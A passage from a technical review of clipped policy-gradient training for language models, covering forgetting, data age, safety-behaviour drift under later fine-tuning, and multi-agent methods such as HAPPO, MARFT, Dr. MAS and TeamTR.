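For language models, the closest test is Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning, which applies the clip to imitation. In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long maths solutions. The comparison of fixed and moving clip centres described earlier was a side experiment. The table gives the models' average scores on six maths benchmarks, which measure the trained skill, and their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

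| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 73.94 | 20.11 | 78.10 |
| Supervised | 47.99 | 54.42 | 36.80 | 33.45 |
| Supervised with KL penalty | 47.08 | 55.44 | 34.51 | 34.19 |
| Clipped | 46.98 | 73.03 | 35.93 | 69.75 |
| Supervised warm-up, then clipped | 48.17 | 55.07 | 38.36 | 33.08 |

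The clipped models learned about as much maths as the others and kept most of their instruction following. The warm-up variant, which began with a phase of ordinary supervised training, had the best maths scores but lost all of clipping's benefit on IFEval. One would expect this from a clip with a moving centre, because after the warm-up the centre was the already damaged model.

The comparison overstates the effect of clipping. Ordinary supervised training used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the clipped version used 1 × 10⁻⁶ and smaller minibatches. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the supervised learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the Qwen model, IFEval rose from 54.42 to 68.87, while scores on the two AIME maths tests fell by less than a point each. This closed more than three quarters of the original IFEval gap of almost 19 points without clipping, so most of that gap came from the learning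 rate. Clipped training with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ scored 71.32 on IFEval and slightly higher than the slower supervised run on both AIME tests, so clipping may still add a few points.

The forgetting was also narrower than one might infer from the IFEval scores alone. Zhu and colleagues ran six other tests outside maths, on science, general knowledge, health and common misconceptions. Ordinary supervised training raised the average score from 57.5 to 58.5 on Qwen and from 48.5 to 53.3 on Llama. Clipping raised it further, to 59.3 on Qwen and 57.5 on Llama. Most of what clipping preserved was therefore the ability to follow instructions about the form of an answer, which a model doesn't practise when it trains on long maths solutions.

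The same pattern appears in larger models and other types of model. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 88.52 on IFEval after clipped training and 50.56 after ordinary supervised training. A model that also reads images scored 63.10 on MMLU before training on text-only maths, 62.44 after clipped training and 45.39 after ordinary supervised training. Neither comparison separates the effect of clipping from that of the learning rate.

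Zhu and colleagues then trained the supervised and clipped models with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, using a clipped objective and no KL penalty. They split each batch into eight minibatches, so the clip could act on seven of the eight updates.

| Starting model | IFEval before reinforcement learning | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 54.42 | 53.89 |
| Qwen, clipped | 73.03 | 73.73 |
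| Llama, supervised | 33.45 | 31.85 |
| Llama, clipped | 69.75 | 71.02 |

Reinforcement learning left instruction-following scores roughly unchanged, whether they started high or low. Either clipping or training on the model's own answers could explain this result, because these runs used both and had no unclipped version for comparison.

### Fresh and reused data

If on-policy data is enough to preserve old skills, the robot model trained without clipping should have kept them, but it didn't. The difference between robots and language models can't fully explain this, because Shenfeld and colleagues' robot model kept its skills under REINFORCE, which has no clip. The age of the training data is a better candidate.

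| Experiment | Training data | Clip | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Fresh at every update | Never active | Mostly kept |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, robot | New attempts at each iteration | None | Kept |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO | Collected in parallel and reused | On | Mostly kept |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO | Collected in parallel and reused | Off | Lost |
| Zhu and colleagues, supervised | Another model's solutions | On | Mostly kept |
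| Zhu and colleagues, supervised | Another model's solutions | Off | Instruction following damaged |

Zhang and colleagues used one machine to train the policy while four others collected attempts, and their settings include a reuse threshold of 3. The policy could therefore learn from attempts that an earlier version had made, and clipping can affect only updates from such data.

An unclipped ratio could do damage because it multiplies the gradient. If an action's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, an old sample of that action has four times the effect on its log-probability. Fresh data would spread that weight over four times as many samples, drawn from a variety of situations. Old data concentrates it on the few samples already collected, so training also reinforces any accidental features of those samples. The problem may be worse for robots that choose continuous movements, because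 a ratio of probability densities has no upper limit, while a token's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its old probability.

Clipping and on-policy sampling would then complement each other. Training on the model's own recent data keeps it close to its starting point, and until new data arrives, clipping stops it from moving too far from the policy that produced the current data. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, since none of the experiments by Shenfeld, Chen or Zhang and their colleagues varied the age of the data and the clip together while measuring old abilities. The Countdown experiment described earlier removed the clip but didn't measure forgetting.

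One result counts against a simple version of the inference. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers, generating a new set at the start of each pass through the training prompts. The model forgot little or nothing, even though there was no clip and the answers were many updates old by the end of a pass. Using a single set of answers from the initial model throughout caused severe forgetting. Old data alone is therefore not enough to cause harm if the model refreshes it periodically. Supervised training has no probability ratio in its gradient, so the harm in the robot model may come from combining old data with an unlimited ratio.

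A proper test would train the same model four times, with fresh or reused data and with or without the clip, and stop every run at the same score on the new task. If the inference is right, removing the clip should hurt old abilities only in the reused-data runs.

### Are the weight updates sparse?

Another proposed explanation is that old abilities may survive because the weights behind them don't change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights, while supervised training changes most of them.

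Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to the number format. Their models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only two or three significant digits. The next number above 0.5 in this format is about 0.504, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 gives 0.5 again after rounding. Ten such updates leave the weight unchanged, whereas in the more precise 32-bit format they would raise it to 0.51. Reinforcement learning tends to make small updates, and rounding erases many of them. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32 bits, the models performed the same but the sparsity was gone.

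Zhang and colleagues still treat sparsity as part of the explanation for their robot results. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by at least 0.1%, and found that clipped PPO changed 15% of the weights and supervised training changed 30%. But their supervised runs used a learning rate 25 times as high as PPO's, which would produce larger weight changes with or without a clip. The evidence shows only a correlation between sparsity and retention, which is how they describe it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiments, the size of the weight change also predicted forgetting much less well than the change in outputs did. Forgetting was sometimes absent after large weight changes and present after small ones.

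### Safety behaviour

Later training can also remove a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral and several sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 32 billion parameters) to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K maths problems, which are unrelated to safety. Across runs, they varied the learning rate, made one or two passes through the data, and trained either all the weights or only small adapters.

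Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the fine-tuned model moved away from the original model. Most runs stayed below a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, or 60 over a 200-token answer, and around that value helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. Larger models lost less of both scores at a given distance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters could all reach high accuracy on chemistry only by losing old abilities. The two findings are compatible because the first compares models at equal distance from the original model and the second compares them at equal progress on the new task.

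These results support the idea that drift endangers safety behaviour, but they don't test clipping, because the maths fine-tuning was supervised and didn't use it. Sabbaghi and colleagues also assume that when the later training is reinforcement learning, trust-region updates keep the model within a fixed neighbourhood. Limiting each update doesn't ensure this, as the example of 20 updates showed.

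The same distance doesn't always cost the same amount of safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues changed the original safety training so that it penalized occasional bad answers more heavily, using the objective

$$-\lambda\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big]$$

in place of the average reward, along with the usual KL penalty. Consider one policy that always scores 0.9 and another that scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 once. Both average 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 the objective gives the first 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second policy is fragile, because a small shift of probability towards its bad answers would lower its average considerably.

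In 48 later fine-tuning runs on Mistral, models with this safety training kept higher safety scores than models trained with ordinary GRPO, even where the KL divergence was small. Both groups learned the maths about equally well, so the higher safety scores weren't simply a result of changing less. The method also protected maths ability when the later task was programming. After the same programming fine-tuning, a model that had learned maths with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on a test of competition problems, while one trained with the modified objective (λ = 2) fell only to 64.5%. The two models' programming scores were almost identical. The harm drift does to an ability therefore depends partly on how the model learned it, and clipping later updates can't change that.

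## How is clipping applied when several agents learn together?

Most methods give each agent its own clipped ratio and add up the results. The approach comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers trained teams of small networks to play games before anyone fine-tuned teams of language models. Current methods for language models still build on it. For example, *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with GRPO to train teams that write and code together.

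### One clipped term per agent

The standard starting point is multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed could match or beat more specialised methods. In the notation of Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, its objective for n agents is

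$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\min\big(r^iA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)\big],\qquad r^i=\frac{\pi^i_\theta(a^i\mid s)}{\pi^i_{\text{old}}(a^i\mid s)}$$

Each agent has its own ratio, but all of them share the advantage A, which depends on how well the team did.

Yu and colleagues tested several clip ranges on simulated StarCraft battles. Ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse final performance, while 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave steadier, consistently high results. They recommend staying below 0.2 and making at most ten passes over each batch on hard tasks. They hypothesize that each agent's task changes as its teammates learn, and that smaller updates reduce this change.

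Two later experiments also favour narrow clipping ranges. In *JointPPO* (2024), with five passes per batch, a team won 90.0% of its battles with ε = 0.05 and 73.1% with ε = 0.2. With ten passes, the gap shrank to about two percentage points. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much an ideal opponent could win against MAPPO in a game with hidden information. The opponent could win 0.121 with ε = 0.02 and 0.218 with ε = 0.2. All of this evidence concerns how well agents learn a game, not how well they keep earlier abilities.

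### When two improvements lower the team's score

Kuba and colleagues use a small game to show why adding up separate terms can fail. Two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the team's score is the product of the two numbers. The curves start with means of −0.25 and 0.25. A KL limit of 0.5 on each agent lets each mean move by up to 1.

| Update | First mean | Second mean | Expected score |
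|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| First agent only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Second agent only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| First agent, then second | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Each agent's change would improve the score if its teammate didn't change, but together the changes make the score much worse. When the agents take turns, the first agent's number is usually positive by the time the second agent updates, so the second agent raises its own number.

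The harm depends on the step size. If both means moved by less than 0.5, the simultaneous update would still improve the score. Limiting each update therefore helps a team if the limit is tight enough.

### Advantage decomposition and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues' remedy starts from an identity called the multi-agent advantage decomposition. Put the agents in any order, and the team's advantage is the sum of one term per agent:

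$$A(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A^m(s,a^{1:m-1},a^m)$$

The term for agent m measures how much its action changes the expected score, given what the agents before it did and averaging over what the agents after it might do.

Suppose a problem gives a distance in miles and asks for an answer in kilometres. The reasoner and the actor can each convert the distance, but neither knows whether the other has done so. The team scores 1 if exactly one of them converts and 0 otherwise. If each converts with probability 0.2, the average score is 0.32.

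| Reasoner | Actor | Score | Team's advantage | Reasoner's term | Actor's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts | Converts | 0 | −0.32 | +0.48 | −0.80 |
| Converts | Doesn't | 1 | +0.68 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
| Doesn't | Converts | 1 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.80 |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

When the reasoner converts, the expected score is 0.80, because the actor usually doesn't. This is 0.48 above the average, so the reasoner's term is +0.48. If the actor then converts as well, the score falls from 0.80 to 0, so the actor's term is −0.80. In every row, the two terms add up to the team's advantage.

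The identity implies that the team improves if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive term, taking the earlier agents' choices into account. Heterogeneous-Agent PPO (HAPPO) applies this to training. It updates the agents one at a time, in a random order, and multiplies the advantage for agent m by the ratios of the agents that have already changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\min\big(r^mM^m,\ \mathrm{clip}(r^m,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)M^m\big)\big],\qquad M^m=\Big(\prod_{j<m}r^j\Big)A$$

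In the example, converting has an average advantage of +0.48 for the actor when the reasoner rarely converts. If an update raised the reasoner's probability of converting from 0.2 to 0.9, the actor's reweighted advantage would be −0.22, and the actor would learn not to convert. If the probability rose only to 0.24, the edge of the clip range, the actor's advantage would fall only to +0.44. The correction matters most when earlier agents' policies have changed a lot within one batch.

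Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's score never falls under an idealised version of this procedure, which subtracts a KL penalty for each agent. HAPPO replaces the penalty with a clip, so it only approximates the proven method. A companion algorithm that enforces a strict KL limit beat HAPPO on almost all of their simulated robot tasks, in which each agent controlled part of a body. HAPPO's clip also limits only the ratio of the agent being updated. If the ratios of seven earlier agents have each reached 1.2, their product can multiply the eighth agent's advantage by about 3.6.

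### MARFT's objective

MARFT, the framework whose paper credits clipping with preserving pretrained abilities, adapts these ideas to language models. Agents in such a team usually take turns and read one another's messages, so Liao and colleagues condition each agent's policy on the messages it has received:

$$L^{\text{MARFT}}=\mathrm{mean}_{i,t}\Big[\min\big(r_{i,t}A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_i(y_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t},c_{i,t})}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t},c_{i,t})}$$

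The mean is over all agents i and rounds t. $y_{i,t}$ is agent i's whole message in round t, $x_{i,t}$ is its role description together with the task, and $c_{i,t}$ contains the other agents' messages that $y_{i,t}$ depends on. $A_t$ is the estimated advantage. For the actor, the ratio compares how likely the current and old actor are to write the same answer after the same recorded plan, so it doesn't reflect the chance that the current reasoner would write a different plan.

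In one version of the paper, Liao and colleagues write that MARFT inherits steady improvement from HAPPO's sequential updates. The printed objective doesn't support this, because it multiplies the ratio by the plain advantage and leaves out HAPPO's factor for earlier agents' changes. MARFT is still correct for very small updates, but for larger ones it has the same weakness as the token-level surrogate, which adds changes that should be multiplied.

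Liao and colleagues also normalise for length. A long message has a low probability because it has many tokens, so they divide its log-probability by the number of tokens or words. This effect already cancels out in the ratio, because both policies score the same message, but normalisation changes what the clip limits. With token normalisation, the ratio becomes the geometric mean of the token ratios, as in GSPO. With ε = 0.2, a 100-token message could then become 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely before the clip acted.

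Another option is to update one agent per pass and cycle through the team. Liao and colleagues recommend this because simultaneous updates leave later agents learning from outdated versions of earlier ones. It takes more computation, and it doesn't remove the problem if all the passes use the same batch, since the actor still trains on plans the reasoner produced before its update.

MARFT can treat either a whole message or a single token as the action. Token-level training has far fewer options to choose from at each step, but the only reward arrives after the last agent's last token, so a value model has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed. Liao and colleagues compared the two using a reasoner and an actor built on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, with English and Chinese maths problems and three random seeds. Message-level training improved faster and more steadily, and ended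 with a higher score in both languages. Their explanation is that naive token-level training optimizes a slightly different problem from the original one. The comparison covers one small team and didn't measure drift, so it is weak evidence about which version better preserves abilities.

They also report some evidence against the preservation claim. They stopped some runs early because, as training went on, the agents could start producing invalid tokens, their choices became much more random, and training collapsed. They describe this as common in reinforcement learning for language models. The clipped objective evidently didn't always prevent the kind of excessive drift they credit it with preventing.

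### Separate clips don't cap the joint ratio

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, write a turn-taking team as a sequence of policies, each conditioned on the text so far. The probability of a whole conversation is then the product of the probabilities of its messages, and the team's joint ratio is the product of the agents' ratios:

$$r^{\text{joint}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}r^i$$

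Every agent can stay within its own clip range while the joint ratio goes far beyond it.

| Agents | Joint ratio if each is at 1.2 | Joint ratio if each is at 0.8 | Upper limit per agent that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.51 | 1.063 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 0.17 | 1.023 |

A shared score makes the agents more likely to reach the clipping limit together, though not always. When a conversation succeeds, every message in it gets a positive advantage, so the updates tend to raise all the probability ratios at once.

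Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, derive a guarantee for separate ratios that depends on the sum of the agents' total variations. To keep this sum fixed, each agent's share has to shrink as the team grows. In StarCraft battles with ε = 0.1, the measured sum grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. As with single models, clipping did not keep every ratio within the clipping range. In a team of five, individual ratios went above 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3. Sun and colleagues suggest ε values of 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of 10 or 27, though 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight to learn well.

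An alternative is to clip the joint ratio, which is the product of the agents' individual ratios. Sun and colleagues tried this with 10 and 27 agents, and it consistently beat separate clipping at the same ε. That comparison favours joint clipping because the same ε is a much tighter limit on the product than on each ratio separately. A fairer test would narrow the range for separate clipping as the number of agents grows. Opposite changes can also cancel out in a joint ratio, as they can in a whole-message ratio. For example, if one agent's ratio is 2 and another's is 0.5, their product is 1.

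### Shared and separate weights

The effect of these updates on pretrained abilities also depends on which weights each agent can change.

| Arrangement | What an update for one agent changes | Consequence for drift |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Every agent | All roles contribute to the drift of a single model |
| One base model with separate adapters | That agent's adapter | Each agent drifts separately, and removing its adapter restores the base model |
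| Separate models | That agent's model | Each agent drifts separately, possibly from a different reference |

When the actor and the reasoner share a model, the actor's clip offers little protection against the reasoner's training. It removes only gradients from the actor's own samples, so the reasoner's samples continue to change the same weights. Liao and colleagues still value sharing because it saves memory, and Yu and colleagues found that it made learning more efficient when the agents had the same kind of role.

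Sharing a policy can also prevent agents from coordinating well. If the reasoner and the actor in the conversion example had identical policies and identical inputs, their best option would be for each to convert half the time, for a score of 0.5. With separate policies, one could always convert and the other never, for a score of 1. Kuba and colleagues prove that in a larger game of this kind the best shared policy achieves only 2/2ⁿ of the best possible score, or 1/128 with eight agents. Language models mostly avoid this problem because different role instructions let the same weights behave differently.

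Separate adapters, which Liao and colleagues used in their experiments, confine any loss of abilities to one role and leave the base model unchanged, but an agent can still lose abilities while its adapter is in use. Fully separate models also confine the loss to one role, but engineers have several models to test and no common base to return to unless they keep the original weights. Each model learns only from its own role's messages, which can make training less stable.

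### Why clipping didn't stabilise a search team

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in a team of three agents, each with a separate model, trained to answer questions with a search engine. A verifier decided whether the team had enough information, a search agent wrote queries, and an answer agent wrote the final answer. Each agent had its own clipped GRPO objective.

When every agent was a separate Qwen2.5-7B model, the size of the search agent's gradient spiked to over 80 and then became an invalid number. The team of agents learned to stop calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues traced the problem to the way GRPO computes advantages, and their method, Dr. MAS, changes only that part of the objective. The table shows the average accuracy over 16 attempts and, after the slash, the share of questions that the team answered correctly at least once in those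 attempts. Both are percentages averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-7B team | Plain GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 28.0 / 40.5 | 43.8 / 58.3 |
| One shared model | 41.5 / 57.0 | 42.5 / 57.7 |

Under plain GRPO, every message in an attempt gets the attempt's standardised score as its advantage. But the agents don't contribute equally to every attempt. Suppose four of five attempts succeed without a search, and the fifth makes three searches and fails. The mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so all three search messages get an advantage of −2. The search agent has no positive examples to balance them, even though the attempt may have failed for another reason.

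Feng and colleagues show that this mismatch multiplies the average squared gradient for agent k by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities over the messages that agent k wrote. In the example, the factor is 4. Dr. MAS standardises each agent's scores with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which brings the factor to 1 whenever the agent's scores vary. In the example they don't vary, so the three searches get an advantage of zero.

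Clipping couldn't correct this because it limits the probability ratio, not the advantage. It also never acts on the first gradient step on a batch, so an inflated gradient passes through that step in full. The search runs used five updates per batch, so clipping could act only after the first had moved the weights. In a separate maths experiment, Feng and colleagues updated the models only on fresh text, so clipping should never have acted, and plain GRPO again produced gradient spikes. Even an update within the clip range can push the policy in the wrong direction, and the next batch then starts from the worse policy.

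This explanation is probably incomplete. With groups of five attempts, as in the search experiment, a standardised score must lie between -2 and 2. The mismatch can therefore at most double the typical gradient in a single step, far too little to explain a value above 80. Repeated biased updates may have made the model unstable. The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Using only each agent's own standard deviation raised average accuracy from 28.0 to 42.9, and using only its own mean raised it to 39.1.

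The evidence that separate models are especially fragile is weaker, since the severe failure occurred in only one of the reported configurations. With separate 3-billion-parameter models, plain GRPO scored 34.5 on the search task and Dr. MAS scored 36.9. On maths with Qwen3-8B, Dr. MAS helped the shared model more than the separate ones. The new normalisation also helped when GSPO's whole-message clip replaced the token-level one, raising the 3-billion-parameter search team's average accuracy from 34.0 to 37.1.

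## What happens when one agent's update changes what the others see?

In a team that shares one conversation, training the reasoner changes the plans that the actor receives. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the moving target problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where one agent's best response changes as another agent learns.

Occupancy is how often a team meets each conversation state when it runs, and occupancy shift is the change in those frequencies after an update. This shift causes problems when engineers update the agents one after another but train them all on the same recorded conversations. Suppose the old reasoner converts miles to kilometres in 5% of its plans, and its update raises this to 60%. The next update makes the actor more likely to convert distances, which raises the team's average score by 0.10 if the plan hasn't already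 converted them and lowers it by 0.20 if it has. On the recorded conversations, the actor's update appears to raise the average score by 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.085. With the new reasoner, it lowers the score by 0.08.

The ratio in the actor's clip doesn't reflect this, because it is conditioned on the recorded plan. A tight clip on the actor would make the harmful change smaller but wouldn't reverse its direction.

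### TeamTR step by step

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a method that collects new conversations after each agent's update and limits the size of each update. The paper's lay summary compares training on old conversations to coaching a basketball player with last season's footage after half the lineup has changed.

The method assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that a fixed rule decides who writes next. At any point in the conversation, the KL divergence between the old and new team therefore equals the divergence between the old and new versions of the agent whose turn it is. Engineers can limit how much the team changes by limiting how much each agent changes, one at a time, without calculating anything over all possible combinations of messages.

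Training runs in stages, and each stage updates every agent once. For each agent in turn:

1. The team as it now stands, including any agents already updated in this stage, produces several conversations for each prompt.
2. The trainer standardises the conversations' scores within each prompt's group, as in GRPO, and caps extreme values. Each message gets its conversation's result as its advantage.
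3. The optimizer updates the chosen agent until its KL divergence from its previous version approaches a limit δ, the radius of the trust region.
4. The new version joins the team before the next agent's turn to train.

For a team of three, the difference from ordinary sequential training is in the conversations that the later agents learn from.

| Agent being updated | Team that produced the data, ordinary sequential training | Team that produced the data, TeamTR |
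|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old 1, old 2, old 3 | Old 1, old 2, old 3 |
| 2 | Old 1, old 2, old 3 | New 1, old 2, old 3 |
| 3 | Old 1, old 2, old 3 | New 1, new 2, old 3 |

The objective for agent j combines a clip with a KL penalty:

$$L^{(j)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(j)}_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi^{(j)}_{\theta}\big)$$

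Here w is the probability ratio for the agent's whole message. The trainer adjusts β during the update to keep the divergence within δ, and it can also stop the update early. This penalty measures distance from the agent as it was just before the update, unlike the penalty that measures distance from the reference policy. Because the old policy comes first in the divergence, the trainer can estimate it from conversations it already has.

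Xie and colleagues set δ to 0.01 for a whole message, averaged over the conversation states that the current team reaches. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to at most √(δ/2), or about 0.07. In the unit-conversion example, one update could raise the reasoner's share of converted plans from 5% to at most 8.7%, and the actor's change would still improve the score by 0.074. The limit is also tighter than a typical clip, since keeping every possible message's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would allow a divergence of about 0.02.

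### Why old data costs more in larger teams

The proof starts with one agent's update. A change of up to √(δ/2) in what an agent writes can affect every later turn, so it matters more in long conversations. The theory represents length with a discount factor γ, which gives later turns less weight, so that roughly 1/(1−γ) turns count. Xie and colleagues show that one update within the radius changes the average of any quantity over conversation states by at most

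$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\delta}$$

times the largest size that the quantity can have. Applying this to the advantage gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

$$\text{improvement}\ \ge\ \text{surrogate gain}-C\sqrt\delta-\text{estimation error},\qquad C=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. With fresh data, each of the n agents incurs the penalty $C\sqrt\delta$ once, so the total is $nC\sqrt\delta$.

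With old data, the second agent trains on conversations that don't reflect the first agent's update, which adds another $C\sqrt\delta$ to its penalty. The third agent's data is missing two updates, so its penalty is three times the first agent's. The total for n agents is $C\sqrt\delta$ multiplied by 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2, which grows with the square of n. For δ = 0.01, √δ is 0.1, and the totals before multiplying by C are as follows.

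| Agents | Old data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

These penalties come from a worst-case bound, so old data may do less harm to a real team. The bound is also loose. By the same inequality, an update within the radius can have a surrogate gain of at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, leaving estimation error aside. The penalty is γ/(1−γ) times that amount. Once γ exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to about two turns, the penalty is larger than any gain the update could achieve, whatever the radius. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the team improves in most conversations, but it is useful for comparing old and fresh data.

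### How the predictions held up

Xie and colleagues tested TeamTR on competition maths, logic puzzles, planning, and tasks that require a model to ask for missing information. Most teams had three agents with separate weights, and most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. A team of three Qwen3-8B models scored 88.1% on the AIME 2024 maths competition with TeamTR and 71.1% with ordinary sequential training. A single Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO scored 39.1%, but it had only one agent's share of the training budget, so that comparison is less fair.

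The test of the predicted growth used teams of two to eight Qwen3-1.7B models, trained on maths with the same number of conversations per stage for both methods. The gap in the table is the difference between the surrogate's value on conversations from the start of the stage and its value on conversations from the partly updated team, summed over the agents. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

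| Agents | Gap, sequential | Gap, TeamTR | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, TeamTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 71.2 | 86.8 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 58.7 | 87.9 |

Xie and colleagues report that the gap grew as team size to the power 1.94 under sequential training and 1.07 under TeamTR. A direct measure of occupancy shift, based on how often each exact conversation text appeared, gave powers of 1.91 and 1.05. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the published gaps gives somewhat higher powers, about 2.3 and 1.2, but the gap still grows much faster under sequential training. Adding agents made the sequentially trained team much worse and the TeamTR team slightly better.

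The nearly linear growth under TeamTR is better than the theory predicts. Fresh sampling stops the agents from training on mismatched conversations, but it doesn't bring the partly updated team closer to the team at the start of the stage, so the bound on this gap is quadratic for both methods. TeamTR's updates must have changed the conversations less than the baseline's did. One likely reason is that the sequential baselines exceeded the KL limit much more often, as Xie and colleagues observed on AIME 2025. If that also happened here, part of the baseline's decline came from larger updates rather than old data.

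The ablations, in which they changed one component at a time, help to separate the two. All of these teams had three Qwen3-8B models.

| Variant | AIME 2024 accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full TeamTR (radius 0.01) | 88.1 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 84.9 | 0.14 |
| Fixed KL penalty only | 80.7 | 0.20 |
| Fresh conversations after every second update | 79.3 | 0.18 |
| Old conversations, reweighted | 74.5 | 0.25 |
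| Old conversations, not reweighted | 71.1 | 0.31 |
| No trust region | 68.3 | 0.42 |

Both components clearly matter. The last two scores are too close to rank, since scores varied by about 3 points between training runs. The variant without a trust region is the most relevant to clipping. Xie and colleagues describe it as letting the radius grow without limit, so it apparently kept the clip. If so, clipping did not keep the team stable even when every agent trained on fresh conversations.

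The radius also matters. A radius of 0.001 gave the smallest gap, 0.05, but only 82.5% accuracy, presumably because the agents could barely learn. With a radius of 0.1, accuracy was 75.1%. Xie and colleagues report stable performance between 0.005 and 0.02 but give no scores for that range. The agents' training order made little difference, with 87.2% for a fixed order and 86.9% for its reverse.

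Reweighting old conversations takes less compute than generating new ones, and HAPPO does something similar when it multiplies the advantage by earlier agents' ratios. But the weight for a whole conversation is a product of ratios for many messages, so a few conversations can dominate the average. By the time the third agent trained, the effective sample size of the reweighted batch was 18% of its nominal size. For the fifth agent in a team of five, it was 4%, and one conversation had a weight of 4,582.

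After only one agent's update, 2.1% of the conversations in the three-agent team had weights above 10, which implies a KL divergence of at least 0.14 over a whole conversation. Either that agent wrote about 14 or more messages per conversation, or the KL limit was looser in practice than 0.01 per message.

Fresh sampling added little overhead in these experiments. Over 40 stages, TeamTR used 158.3 million tokens, 11.1% more than the 142.5 million used by sequential training, and each update took 12% longer. Sequential training collects one batch per stage, so collecting a batch of the same size for each of three agents would have tripled the sampling. TeamTR must therefore have kept the overhead small by using smaller batches for each update, and the overhead would be larger for a team that needs large batches.

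### Replacing an agent

Swapping one agent for a different model is an extreme case of occupancy shift. Xie and colleagues trained a team of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 20 stages and then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B. Although the new model was much stronger, the team's AIME 2024 accuracy immediately fell by 18.3 points.

They then made the new agent more compatible in steps. The last step, which they call alignment, trains the new agent to imitate the old agent's messages in 500 recorded contexts until the KL divergence between the two agents is within the radius.

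| Changes made, cumulative | Immediate drop in accuracy | Accuracy at stage 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| New model's marked reasoning blocks turned off | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Same format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8 |
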